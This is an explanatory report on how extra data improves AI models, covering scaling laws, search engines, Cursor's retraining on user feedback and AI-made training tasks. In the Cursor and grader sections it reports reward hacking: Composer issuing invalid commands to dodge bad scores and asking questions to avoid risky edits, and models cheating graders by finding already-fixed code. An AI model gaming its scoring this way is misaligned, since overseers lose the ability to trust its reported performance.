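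## How much additional data improves general-purpose AI models

Language models already learn from trillions of words, so the value of more data depends on how much a model can still improve. Researchers usually measure this by the model's loss, which is high when the model is bad at predicting the next token of unfamiliar text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a probability of about 15%.

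### The scaling law and its constants

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The formula they fitted to the results is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

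where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the published constants fitted the results badly. They recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their software had stopped before it found the best fit. The table gives the unrounded original constants next to the new ones.

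| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The new data exponent has a standard error of 0.02. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) reports a similar exponent, 0.353, for a different collection of web text.

### What 18% more data would do

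Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. With the newer constants, the loss is 1.893, the sum of a floor of 1.817, a size term of 0.044 and a data term of 0.032. A decade of 6% growth would produce 18% more data than a decade of 3% growth. Training on 18% more data would shrink the data term by about 6%, because 1.18^(−0.3658) is 0.941, and would lower the loss by 0.002. The probability the model assigns to the right token would rise from 15.06% to 15.09%.

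The table extends this calculation to larger increases. The last column shows how long the training set would take to reach each size if it grew by 3% a year.

| Training data | Loss | Fall in loss | Years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 1.893 | – | – |
| 18% more | 1.891 | 0.002 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 1.886 | 0.007 | 23 |
| Ten times as much | 1.875 | 0.018 | 78 |
| Unlimited | 1.862 | 0.032 | – |

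A developer could get the same benefit as 18% more data by making the model 13% larger. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. At that pace, the developer would have enough computing power to train the larger model after about a month.

A fall of 0.002 is 0.1% of the total loss but 2.4% of the excess loss, which is the part above the floor and the only part that training can remove. The elasticity of excess loss to data is about −0.15. If productivity were the inverse of excess loss, its elasticity to data would be 0.15, not far from the 0.2 that Farboodi and colleagues use as an illustration. However, nobody has shown that output rises proportionally as excess loss falls.

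The example also extrapolates far beyond the largest original runs, to 25 times their parameters and 30 times their tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to balance model size and data, but predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula, when fitted to the smaller runs, predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power widened.

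One reason may be that the formula adds up the effects of size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared hundreds of training runs and found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

In one set of runs, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models well beyond the fitted range. In the data loop, extra data is therefore worth more if developers are also building larger models.

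Scaling laws can accurately forecast the loss of even the largest models. *Universal scaling law* (2026) reports that a forecast based mostly on much smaller models came within 0.3% of the final loss of a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But that error is three times the 0.1% gain in the example, so a gain that small would be hard to detect by comparing a finished model with its forecast.

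### What the average loss can hide

Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla's loss, estimated with the newer constants, is only 0.026 (1.3%) lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. If MMLU scores rose at the same rate as loss fell, 18% more data in the earlier example would add about half a percentage point.

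A smooth fall in average loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on any particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, after smaller models have shown no progress. Performance on other tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves.

The average loss can also hide a large improvement on a rare kind of text. Suppose vets' invoices make up one in a thousand of the tokens on which a developer measures the loss. If new data lowers the loss on invoices from 4 to 2, the average falls by only 0.002. This is the same fall as in the example above, although the model has become much better at predicting the text of invoices.

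Tasks with little data gain most from each new example. Suppose the same formula held separately for a specialised kind of text with only 1 billion tokens. An extra 180 million tokens would then lower the loss on that text by 0.06, about 34 times the gain from adding 2.7 trillion tokens to a general training set of 15 trillion. The more a model can learn the specialised text from related material, the more this comparison exaggerates the difference.

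Kim and colleagues found diminishing returns when they further trained a small Llama model on mathematical text. The model initially averaged 24.3% on three mathematics tests. Training on 4 billion tokens raised the average to 30.6%, and training on the full 73 billion tokens raised it to 39.2%. The first 5% of the data therefore produced 42% of the improvement.

An insurer's records might be similarly valuable to a model that wasn't trained on any disputed claims. The 0.002 estimate is a reasonable guide to the value of additional general text, but it could greatly understate the value of records from work that AI developers' training data hardly covers.

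### Training when data is scarce

The same experiments show how much developers can gain from better use of existing data. In their main tests, Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing power. With standard methods, making the model too large or repeating the text too many times made predictions worse, because the model fitted its training text too closely.

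Kim and colleagues limited this problem by penalising large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited computing power, these changes would lower the loss from 3.75 to 3.17, and that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. That estimate assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, but a combination of five models performed as well as standard methods given 3.75 times as much data.

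If data grew by 3% a year, a 5.17-fold increase would take 56 years. But better training doesn't seem to change the percentage by which new data reduces the data term. Kim and colleagues found data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all their methods, so 18% more data would cut the data term by about 4% with any of them. The data term is about a third smaller with the best method, so the same percentage cut is about a third smaller in absolute terms.

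Developers may not get the full gain in practice. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best results can require more consecutive training steps than a developer could finish in a reasonable time. Its tests used at most 3 billion tokens, a 5,000th of the data in the 15-trillion-token example, and its findings may not apply to the different model designs that many large developers use.

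According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. After that, the gains from repetition fell quickly and new data became more useful. Repetition can therefore postpone a data shortage, but developers who already repeat their data several times would value new data more.

### Practice problems and transfer between tasks

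AI companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, provide some of the clearest public evidence. They trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems that each model got wrong. That share followed the formula

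log(share wrong) = constant − k × log(data).

Here k is the percentage fall in errors from 1% more data. It was higher for larger models but rose much less beyond 32 billion parameters. The formula sets no lower limit on errors, although they presumably cannot keep falling at the same rate for problems that are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the answer key.

The amount of practice mattered more than the number of different problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of practice constant and reused smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. On this evidence, 2,000 problems used 25 times each would teach a model about as much mathematics as 50,000 used once. An employer with a few thousand well-documented cases might therefore have enough to train on, if it could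 check the answers as reliably as a mathematics teacher can.

The models improved on new mathematics problems, both easy and hard, but gained little in programming and science, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. This is evidence against strong data spillovers between occupations.

Training a model on more types of problem seems to improve its results on types it hasn't trained on. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 programs that each generate a different type of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and check the answers. In one set of experiments, they kept 50 types out of training and found that training on more of the other types improved results on those 50.

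After a small model stopped improving on its original training problems, training it on all 400 types raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the score by only 0.5 points, even though it used more than three times as much computing power.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training models on programming also improved their mathematics. A model trained on 20,000 generated problems of four types improved more at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Tan and colleagues used different models and tested transfer from mathematics to programming, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a new type of problem can help more than additional examples of a familiar type.

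Economic growth mostly supplies more data of familiar types. If a pet insurer grows by 6%, it receives 6% more claims, most of which resemble earlier ones. It would get a new type of data if it started recording the phone calls in which its adjusters question vets.

### Whether past progress came from data or from algorithms

Data's contribution to past progress is another measure of its value. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data produced much of the improvement that greater computing power can't explain, though forecasters often attribute all of it to better algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes mainly to a larger training set chosen to suit the tasks developers want models to do. Millidge also points to developers' spending on expert-written material,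 and puts the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

Millidge relies mostly on experience in the field and admits to offering no detailed evidence. To test the claim directly, Millidge proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were largely independent, so developers did not need the newest design to benefit from the newest data.

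This result supports Millidge, but only for small models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. The experiment also used fairly easy benchmarks, and it couldn't measure the main benefit of some new designs, which is to make very large training runs possible.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, are often cited for a different view, that better algorithms let models learn more from the same data. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their method treats progress as an increase in the effective size of the training set:

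effective data = actual data × e^(rate × years).

In a comparison of a 2012 model with GPT-3, growth in the amount of data accounts for 32.4% of the improvement, more efficient use of data for 16.8%, and more efficient use of parameters for 2.1%.

The result may not apply to every kind of AI. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a similar method for image recognition and found that better use of computing power explained 4 to 11 times as much of the variation in performance as better use of data.

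Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot separate better algorithms from better data. If a developer removes spam from a training set and the model then needs half as many tokens, the method counts this as a doubling of data efficiency. Their estimate is therefore compatible with Millidge's argument. Anson Ho has since moved closer to that view, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data probably accounts for most of the gain. Ho adds that a few new designs whose benefits grow with computing power were also important, but is unsure whether these two factors fully explain the pace of progress.

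The two interpretations have different consequences for the data loop. If better algorithms let models learn more from the same data, a 1% increase in actual records still cuts the data term by the same percentage as before. The loop continues to work, but it accounts for little of the total progress.

If Millidge is right, suitable data can be far more valuable than its token count suggests. That would strengthen the loop if ordinary work produced such data. An insurer's settled claims, for example, match the job of settling claims much more closely than web pages do. But most of the gains Millidge describes came from selecting existing text or paying for new material. Growth can help pay for that material, but much of the money comes from investors who expect future profits, so spending can rise long before output does.

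Most of the text collections in the 2019–2025 experiment are different selections from the same web archive, so the factor of 12.0 mainly measures better use of existing text. The data loop depends on the value of new high-quality data, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lists as a question for future research.

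## What products that learn from their users show

A product retrained on its own users' behaviour is a more direct test of the data loop than scaling laws for general web text, because the new data comes from the job the product already does. Researchers have studied the loop in sales forecasting and web search, and the maker of a code editor has published results from retraining several times a day on its users' reactions.

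### Sales forecasts at Amazon

Amazon forecasts how many units of each product it will sell, and its later sales show how wrong it was. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, separated two ways in which Amazon's data can grow. The company can sell more products, or it can sell the same products for longer. In theory both should help, with the forecast error shrinking in line with

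1/√N + 1/√T,

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which a product has been on sale. Both terms have diminishing returns. To halve the second one, Amazon needs a history four times as long, such as sixteen weeks instead of four, or eight years instead of two.

In practice, Amazon's sales forecasts for a product, such as a toaster, improved with a longer history of that product's sales, but records of other products added very little.

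This is a problem for the data loop, because economic growth doesn't give a product a longer sales history. If Amazon's business grows by 10%, a toaster that went on sale a year ago still has one year of history. Growth could help in a way that N and T don't capture, since a product that sells more units each week has a less erratic record.

### Web search

Search engines record which results people click, then use those clicks to rank results for the next person. The usual measure of quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result.

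In *Data Network Effects* (2019), Schaefer and Sapi analysed about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010. They counted only a user's last click, because people often try the top result first and then come back for another. For each search term, they compared the first hundred searches of the month with the last hundred. For terms that started with a click-through rate of 25% and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points if users had long histories with Yahoo and by 4.8 points if their histories were short. The gains slowed as searches accumulated, and terms that started with a high rate improved less.

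A click is more informative when the search engine already knows something about the person who made it. In *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), Schäfer and Sapi conclude that ignoring this interaction may lead researchers to underestimate the advantages of scale. Growth in which existing customers do more might therefore produce more useful data than growth that only brings in new customers. But Schäfer and Sapi could not assign long and short search histories at random, so their result may partly reflect frequent users searching for different things.

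*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, that varied the amount of data directly. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm with twelve different amounts of past click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. To simulate having half the data, it halved the number of recorded clicks on each result and rounded down. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from.

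For the most popular 5% of queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data. For the rest, quality was still improving with all of it. Users typed each of these rarer queries only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of all searches. Cliqz matched Google on popular queries and did much worse on rare ones. The experiment probably understates the value of data because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts, and doing so would have lowered quality further.

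Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated what a much larger search engine would gain. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing as people began to use them. They counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from Bing putting a different result at the top, because click-through rates can also change for reasons unrelated to data. For example, people who search for a news event on the first day may want to read about it, while later users may only want to check the date.

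Each doubling of the number of searches, from a single search up to about 10,000, raised the click-through rate by a similar amount. If Bing also had Google's data, its average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their research speculative because it relies on strong assumptions and applies results from new search terms to established ones.

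Their fitted curve implies a rough elasticity, calculated for this reference. Doubling Bing's searches would add about 0.6 percentage points to its click-through rate, so 1% more data would raise the rate by about 0.04%. This elasticity is near the bottom of the 0.03 to 0.10 range that Jones and Tonetti use for output, though click-through rate is a very different measure from output.

The German and American results are compatible, even though Klein and colleagues recommend that Google share its data with competitors and Allcott and colleagues find that sharing would do little. The two search engines were at very different points on the curve. Cliqz had almost no data on most of the queries it received, whereas Bing already had a great deal. A newcomer can therefore have a strong data loop in a market where the established firms have a weak one.

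Allcott and colleagues also simulated the full loop, in which better results attract users and the users' clicks improve the results. To measure how much users care about quality, they first ran an experiment with 2,354 people. They paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of this group. The reversal reduced Bing's market share by only 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points.

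In the simulation, the feedback made changes in market share only about 1% larger, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.01. The loop is weak because more data improves the results only slightly and users hardly respond when the results improve. The effects stayed small even with the largest user response that the experiment allows.

### Coding assistants

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next change. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs two hours or less to release a new version and collect the data for the next one.

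The training method is reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to stay silent unless it expects at least a 25% chance of success.

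The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number of rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Tab improved by interrupting people less, but these figures don't show that it could write much more of their code.

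Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its AI agent for whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Each round of training uses billions of tokens from conversations with users. Cursor compared versions on live users and found that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, while dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%.

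Composer also learned to exploit Cursor's scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the scoring. Data from ordinary use can therefore still need a lot of skilled work before it improves a product.

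Cursor's comparisons are good evidence that training on users' reactions helped. They don't show how much more Composer would have improved with twice as many users, and Cursor hasn't published a curve showing where the gains flatten. Cursor does say that the feedback is noisy and that it needs large batches to make progress. A competitor with a hundredth of the users could still learn this way, but it would need about three weeks to collect as much feedback as Cursor collects in five hours.

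Most of Composer's ability probably comes from sources other than its users' behaviour. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. It then trained the model on a large collection of code and on simulated programming tasks. Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents. Cursor has not disclosed all the data it used, so user behaviour may have contributed, but a company without users could also have started from Kimi 2.5.

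### Cars and robots

Driverless cars are a popular example of the data loop, and the findings on search engines suggest that data on rare situations would be the most valuable. Like search queries, driving situations include a few that are very common and many that are rare. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 50 million miles a year. It would record 500 examples of a situation that occurs once every 100,000 miles, but only one of a situation that occurs once every 50 million miles. Doubling the fleet would add little to what the developer knows about the first situation, but it would double the evidence on the second.

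Staging such rare events on a test track or in a simulation may be more practical than waiting for them. Jackson and colleagues point out that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer far more faithfully than the physical world in which a robot works. Records of real operation should therefore be worth more to a maker of warehouse robots than to a maker of coding assistants, at least until simulations of physical work improve.

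A fleet's crash rate is a poor measure of the value of its driving data. While a fleet grows, its developer usually also installs better sensors and trains larger models, and any of these changes could make the cars safer. A version of the Cliqz experiment would be more informative, with the developer training the same driving software on 20%, 50% and 100% of the fleet's records and comparing the results on the same roads.

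### Separating data from size

The same difficulty affects almost any comparison between firms. Large firms tend to have more data and better products, but they also employ more engineers and buy more computing power. Suppose one insurer has ten times as many claims as another and ten times as many engineers, and 1% more of either raises the quality of its AI system by 0.1%. The larger insurer's system will be 58% better. An economist who attributed the whole difference to data would estimate an elasticity of 0.2, twice the true figure. A good product also attracts customers, who bring more data, so some of the correlation reflects the effect of quality on data.

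Veldkamp and Chung note that the number of products and the length of their histories explain only part of the improvement in Amazon's forecasts over time. They suggest that new models and better technology were responsible for the rest. Someone who knew only that Amazon's data and accuracy had grown together might have attributed all of the improvement to the data.

Groh, Pfäuti and Saidi (2024), in *Monetary Policy and Business Cycles in the Data Economy*, looked for the data loop in a large sample of American companies. They measured each company's use of data by the share of its staff whose LinkedIn profiles listed jobs such as data scientist or data analyst. Among companies with any such staff, those with more of them gained market share in booms. In the researchers' model, this happens only if the data loop is strong enough to amplify the effect of the boom.

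This evidence is indirect. A company with many data scientists may sell things that people buy more of in good times. Across all companies, including those without data staff, the pattern was reversed, with companies that used more data gaining market share in slumps. Groh and colleagues explain this by arguing that companies without data staff have no loop. But in their model, companies with better access to data are larger even without a loop, so size and data would go together in either case.

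Experiments avoid much of this problem. Besides their own, Klein and colleagues describe a randomised trial at a small Chinese search engine that had been using search suggestions from the market leader. When it lost access to them, the click-through rate on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. But this drop reflects the value of the leader's algorithm as well as its data.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others have proposed a much stronger version of the loop. A new employee improves over months by making mistakes and remembering the corrections. Most AI models do not learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed until the developer trains a new version. An AI agent can keep notes on past jobs, but notes are a limited substitute for practice. In 2025 Patel argued that AI systems able to learn on the job could also combine what all their copies had learned, so wide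 deployment would make them better at many jobs at once.

If 10,000 copies of a claims system each settle 50 claims a day, they settle 500,000 a day together. A human adjuster working at the same speed for 220 days a year would need about 45 years to settle that many. How much the system gains from the extra claims depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table shows how much better a system would become by learning from many copies instead of one, using the elasticity of 0.04 from web search and the 0.2 that Farboodi and colleagues use as an illustration.

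| Copies that share what they learn | Improvement at an elasticity of 0.04 | Improvement at an elasticity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 100,000 | 1.6 times | 10 times |

The table assumes that every copy's experience is equally useful to all the others, but some of it would not be. Knowing that one local vet always forgets to itemise anaesthetics is useful to an adjuster who handles that vet's claims, but not to an insurer in another country. Customers may also refuse to let their records train a system that their competitors use.

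Patel's proposal depends even more on how much a system can learn from each example. An employee may need only one correction to stop making a mistake. If AI systems could learn as efficiently and then share the lesson, the elasticities from web search would be a poor guide, because search engines learn by counting clicks. A system that understood the reason for a correction could apply it to cases that looked different.

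Cursor has achieved part of this. By 2026 it could combine feedback from all its users and give every user the updated model within hours. According to Cursor, most developers trained on fixed datasets and released new models every few months. But each update requires billions of tokens, and the measured gains are a few per cent. Composer also learns mainly from short exchanges, in which the user usually responds within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge finished work. It was still adapting its method to such tasks, and was only exploring how to tailor the model to a particular organisation. This is still far from an AI system that joins a company, learns the job from a few corrections and passes the lessons on to every other copy.

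### From one firm to the whole economy

Firm-level experiments can measure how much a product improves with more data, which is one step in the loop. They are less informative about total output, because a firm with a better product may grow mainly by taking customers from competitors.

Even then, one firm's gain need not equal another's loss. Suppose two search engines split the market equally, and then one grows to 90%. It now has 1.8 times as much data as before, and the other has a fifth as much. If each doubling of data adds 0.6 percentage points to the click-through rate, as it would for Bing, the larger engine gains about 0.5 points and the smaller one loses about 1.4. Because nine in ten people use the larger engine, the average user's rate rises by about 0.3 points, a small, one-time gain from concentrating the data.

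Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Google had to share its click data with Bing, users would gain the equivalent of about one cent each per year. The gain is small because few people use Bing, and most people who don't use it would never notice that it had improved. Users would gain $5.92 each if they were freed from the mistaken beliefs and inertia that keep them from using the search engine they would prefer.

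Strong loops inside individual firms could even slow the economy down, because departing workers take their know-how with them but not the firm's data. Veldkamp and Chung cite research that attributes the decline in American business dynamism mainly to knowledge spreading more slowly from the largest firms to the smallest, and suggest that the growing use of data could be a cause. Klein and colleagues cite a related theoretical result that one of them helped derive. If user data makes innovation cheaper, the firm with the most data can quickly copy any improvement by a smaller competitor. The competitor then has little reason to innovate, which leaves the leader under little pressure to innovate quickly.

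Firm-level results can also miss benefits outside the firm. A lawyer who finds the right precedent sooner can take on more clients, but the search engine records only a click. Cursor measures how often programmers keep Composer's edits, while much of the economic value depends on what their employers' customers can do with the finished software.

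## Whether AI-made data can replace data from the economy

AI developers can pay people to create data or have AI systems generate it, rather than wait for customers to supply it. If that works for most jobs, AI can keep improving whether or not the economy grows. But some economists expect AI-made data to do harm. In their models, AI output crowds out what people would have produced and the stock of data gets worse, which partly reverses the data loop. Which effect dominates for a given task depends mainly on whether there is a way to tell good output from bad without relying on the AI system itself.

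### How practice turns into training data

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from companies that build or use practice tasks for AI systems. Each task has an instruction, such as to fix a software bug, and a grader, which is often a program. The model attempts the fix, and the grader runs the software's tests and scores the result. Training then adjusts the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. Developers can also save successful attempts to use as worked examples.

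The model learns by comparing many attempts at the same task. Suppose it makes 64 attempts and 4 pass, for an average score of 0.0625. In a simplified version of a common method, the credit for each attempt is its score minus the average, so each success gets +0.94 and each failure −0.06. If all the attempts fail or all pass, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

Tasks therefore have to be hard but not too hard. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Tasks that were too hard become useful as the model improves and starts to solve them.

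The new information in this process comes from the grader. A model retrained on all its attempts would mostly learn to do what it already does. The tests identify the fixes that work, which the model could not reliably do by itself. The supply of such data depends on computing power and the number of good tasks, and a developer can increase both without new customers.

A grader is useful only if a high score means the model did the job. Barber and Denain's interviewees named cheating as their main worry. In one example, a model finds a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Composer's invalid commands were a similar way to cheat. In both cases, people have to notice the problem and correct the scoring.

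### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics suits this method best because a computer can check a proof line by line. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes new results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, alarmed many people in the AI industry.

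Economic growth can hardly explain results like these. An economy that grows by 3% might employ slightly more mathematicians, who would write slightly more proofs. Practice on problems with checkable answers is a far more plausible cause, and AI companies first used it on a large scale in mathematics and coding.

But we can't tell from a finished proof how the AI learned to write it. Language models also learn from human writing, including mathematics papers, and practice may work only because that writing gives them a good start. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, but Go has complete rules and a clear winner. For language models, there is stronger evidence that practice can replace a growing flow of human data than that it can replace the initial stock.

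### Simulated workplaces and paid experts

Developers now want to train AI on office work in the same way. They buy copies of spreadsheet programs, shopping sites and financial terminals in which an AI can practise. A task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which a grader compares with a correct one. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

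In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such material over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, excluding the cost of the simulated software. That sum is about 0.003% of annual US output, so AI companies could spend many times more even if the economy didn't grow.

The amount is small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. If budgets reflect how much each input improves models, 1% more practice material might improve them about a twentieth as much as 1% more computing power. This estimate is rough because it compares one company's plan with a projection for another.

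Surge and Scale AI, the data suppliers whose revenue Millidge put at around $1 billion each, seem to have earned somewhat more. Dataconomy (2025) reports revenue of $1.2 billion for Surge in 2024, and SemiAnalysis reports more than $1.4 billion for Scale AI. Surge has since set up a group to build practice environments. SemiAnalysis explains that copying websites takes a lot of routine programming, which is one reason AI companies pay outsiders to do it.

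Many of the people who call this material essential also sell it. Mechanize, a start-up that reportedly works with Anthropic, specialises in a small number of realistic environments. It estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing power. That estimate supports buying its products, since a cheap, faulty task would waste that money. The founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed have a similar financial interest. What AI companies pay for the material is better evidence that it is useful, though companies can overpay.

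AI-made data could replace some of a pet insurer's records. A developer could write a policy, invent thousands of invoices and calculate the correct payment for each. An AI system could learn the policy's rules from these without seeing a real claim. But the developer would also have to anticipate every odd way vets fill in invoices and owners misunderstand their cover, whereas real records would supply those cases.

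However, a few real records might yield many training tasks. One simulated program can support hundreds of tasks, and a builder could turn a single disputed claim into many variations. This makes a varied sample of real work more valuable, and it matters less whether an insurer has 100,000 claims or 110,000.

### Work that has no cheap check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with results that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They also discuss medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. An AI system that had to wait for a trial after each attempt would get very little practice.

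METR found a similar gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

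In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI usage, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both resulting papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes when it repeated one of the projects.

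Training a model on such projects would be expensive for an AI company. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so 64 attempts at one question would cost up to about $96,000, plus the cost of the experiments. If an expert needed a day to judge each paper, grading them would take 64 working days, whereas a computer can often test a bug fix in seconds. If all 64 papers failed, the model would learn nothing from a simple accept-or-reject score.

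Expert judgement is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A model trained on their verdicts would often be rewarded for weak work or penalised for good work.

AI systems might eventually do the grading themselves. In the same experiment, AI reviewers rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But every draft was poor, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. The agents also made little use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to their findings instead of changing direction.

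There is less evidence that the gap is growing than that it exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rely partly on the two-paper experiment, which they helped to run, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with figures for real work. The estimates are 33 times as long as the figure for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. But the benchmark estimates are extrapolations, and real work can be harder for other reasons, such as vague instructions.

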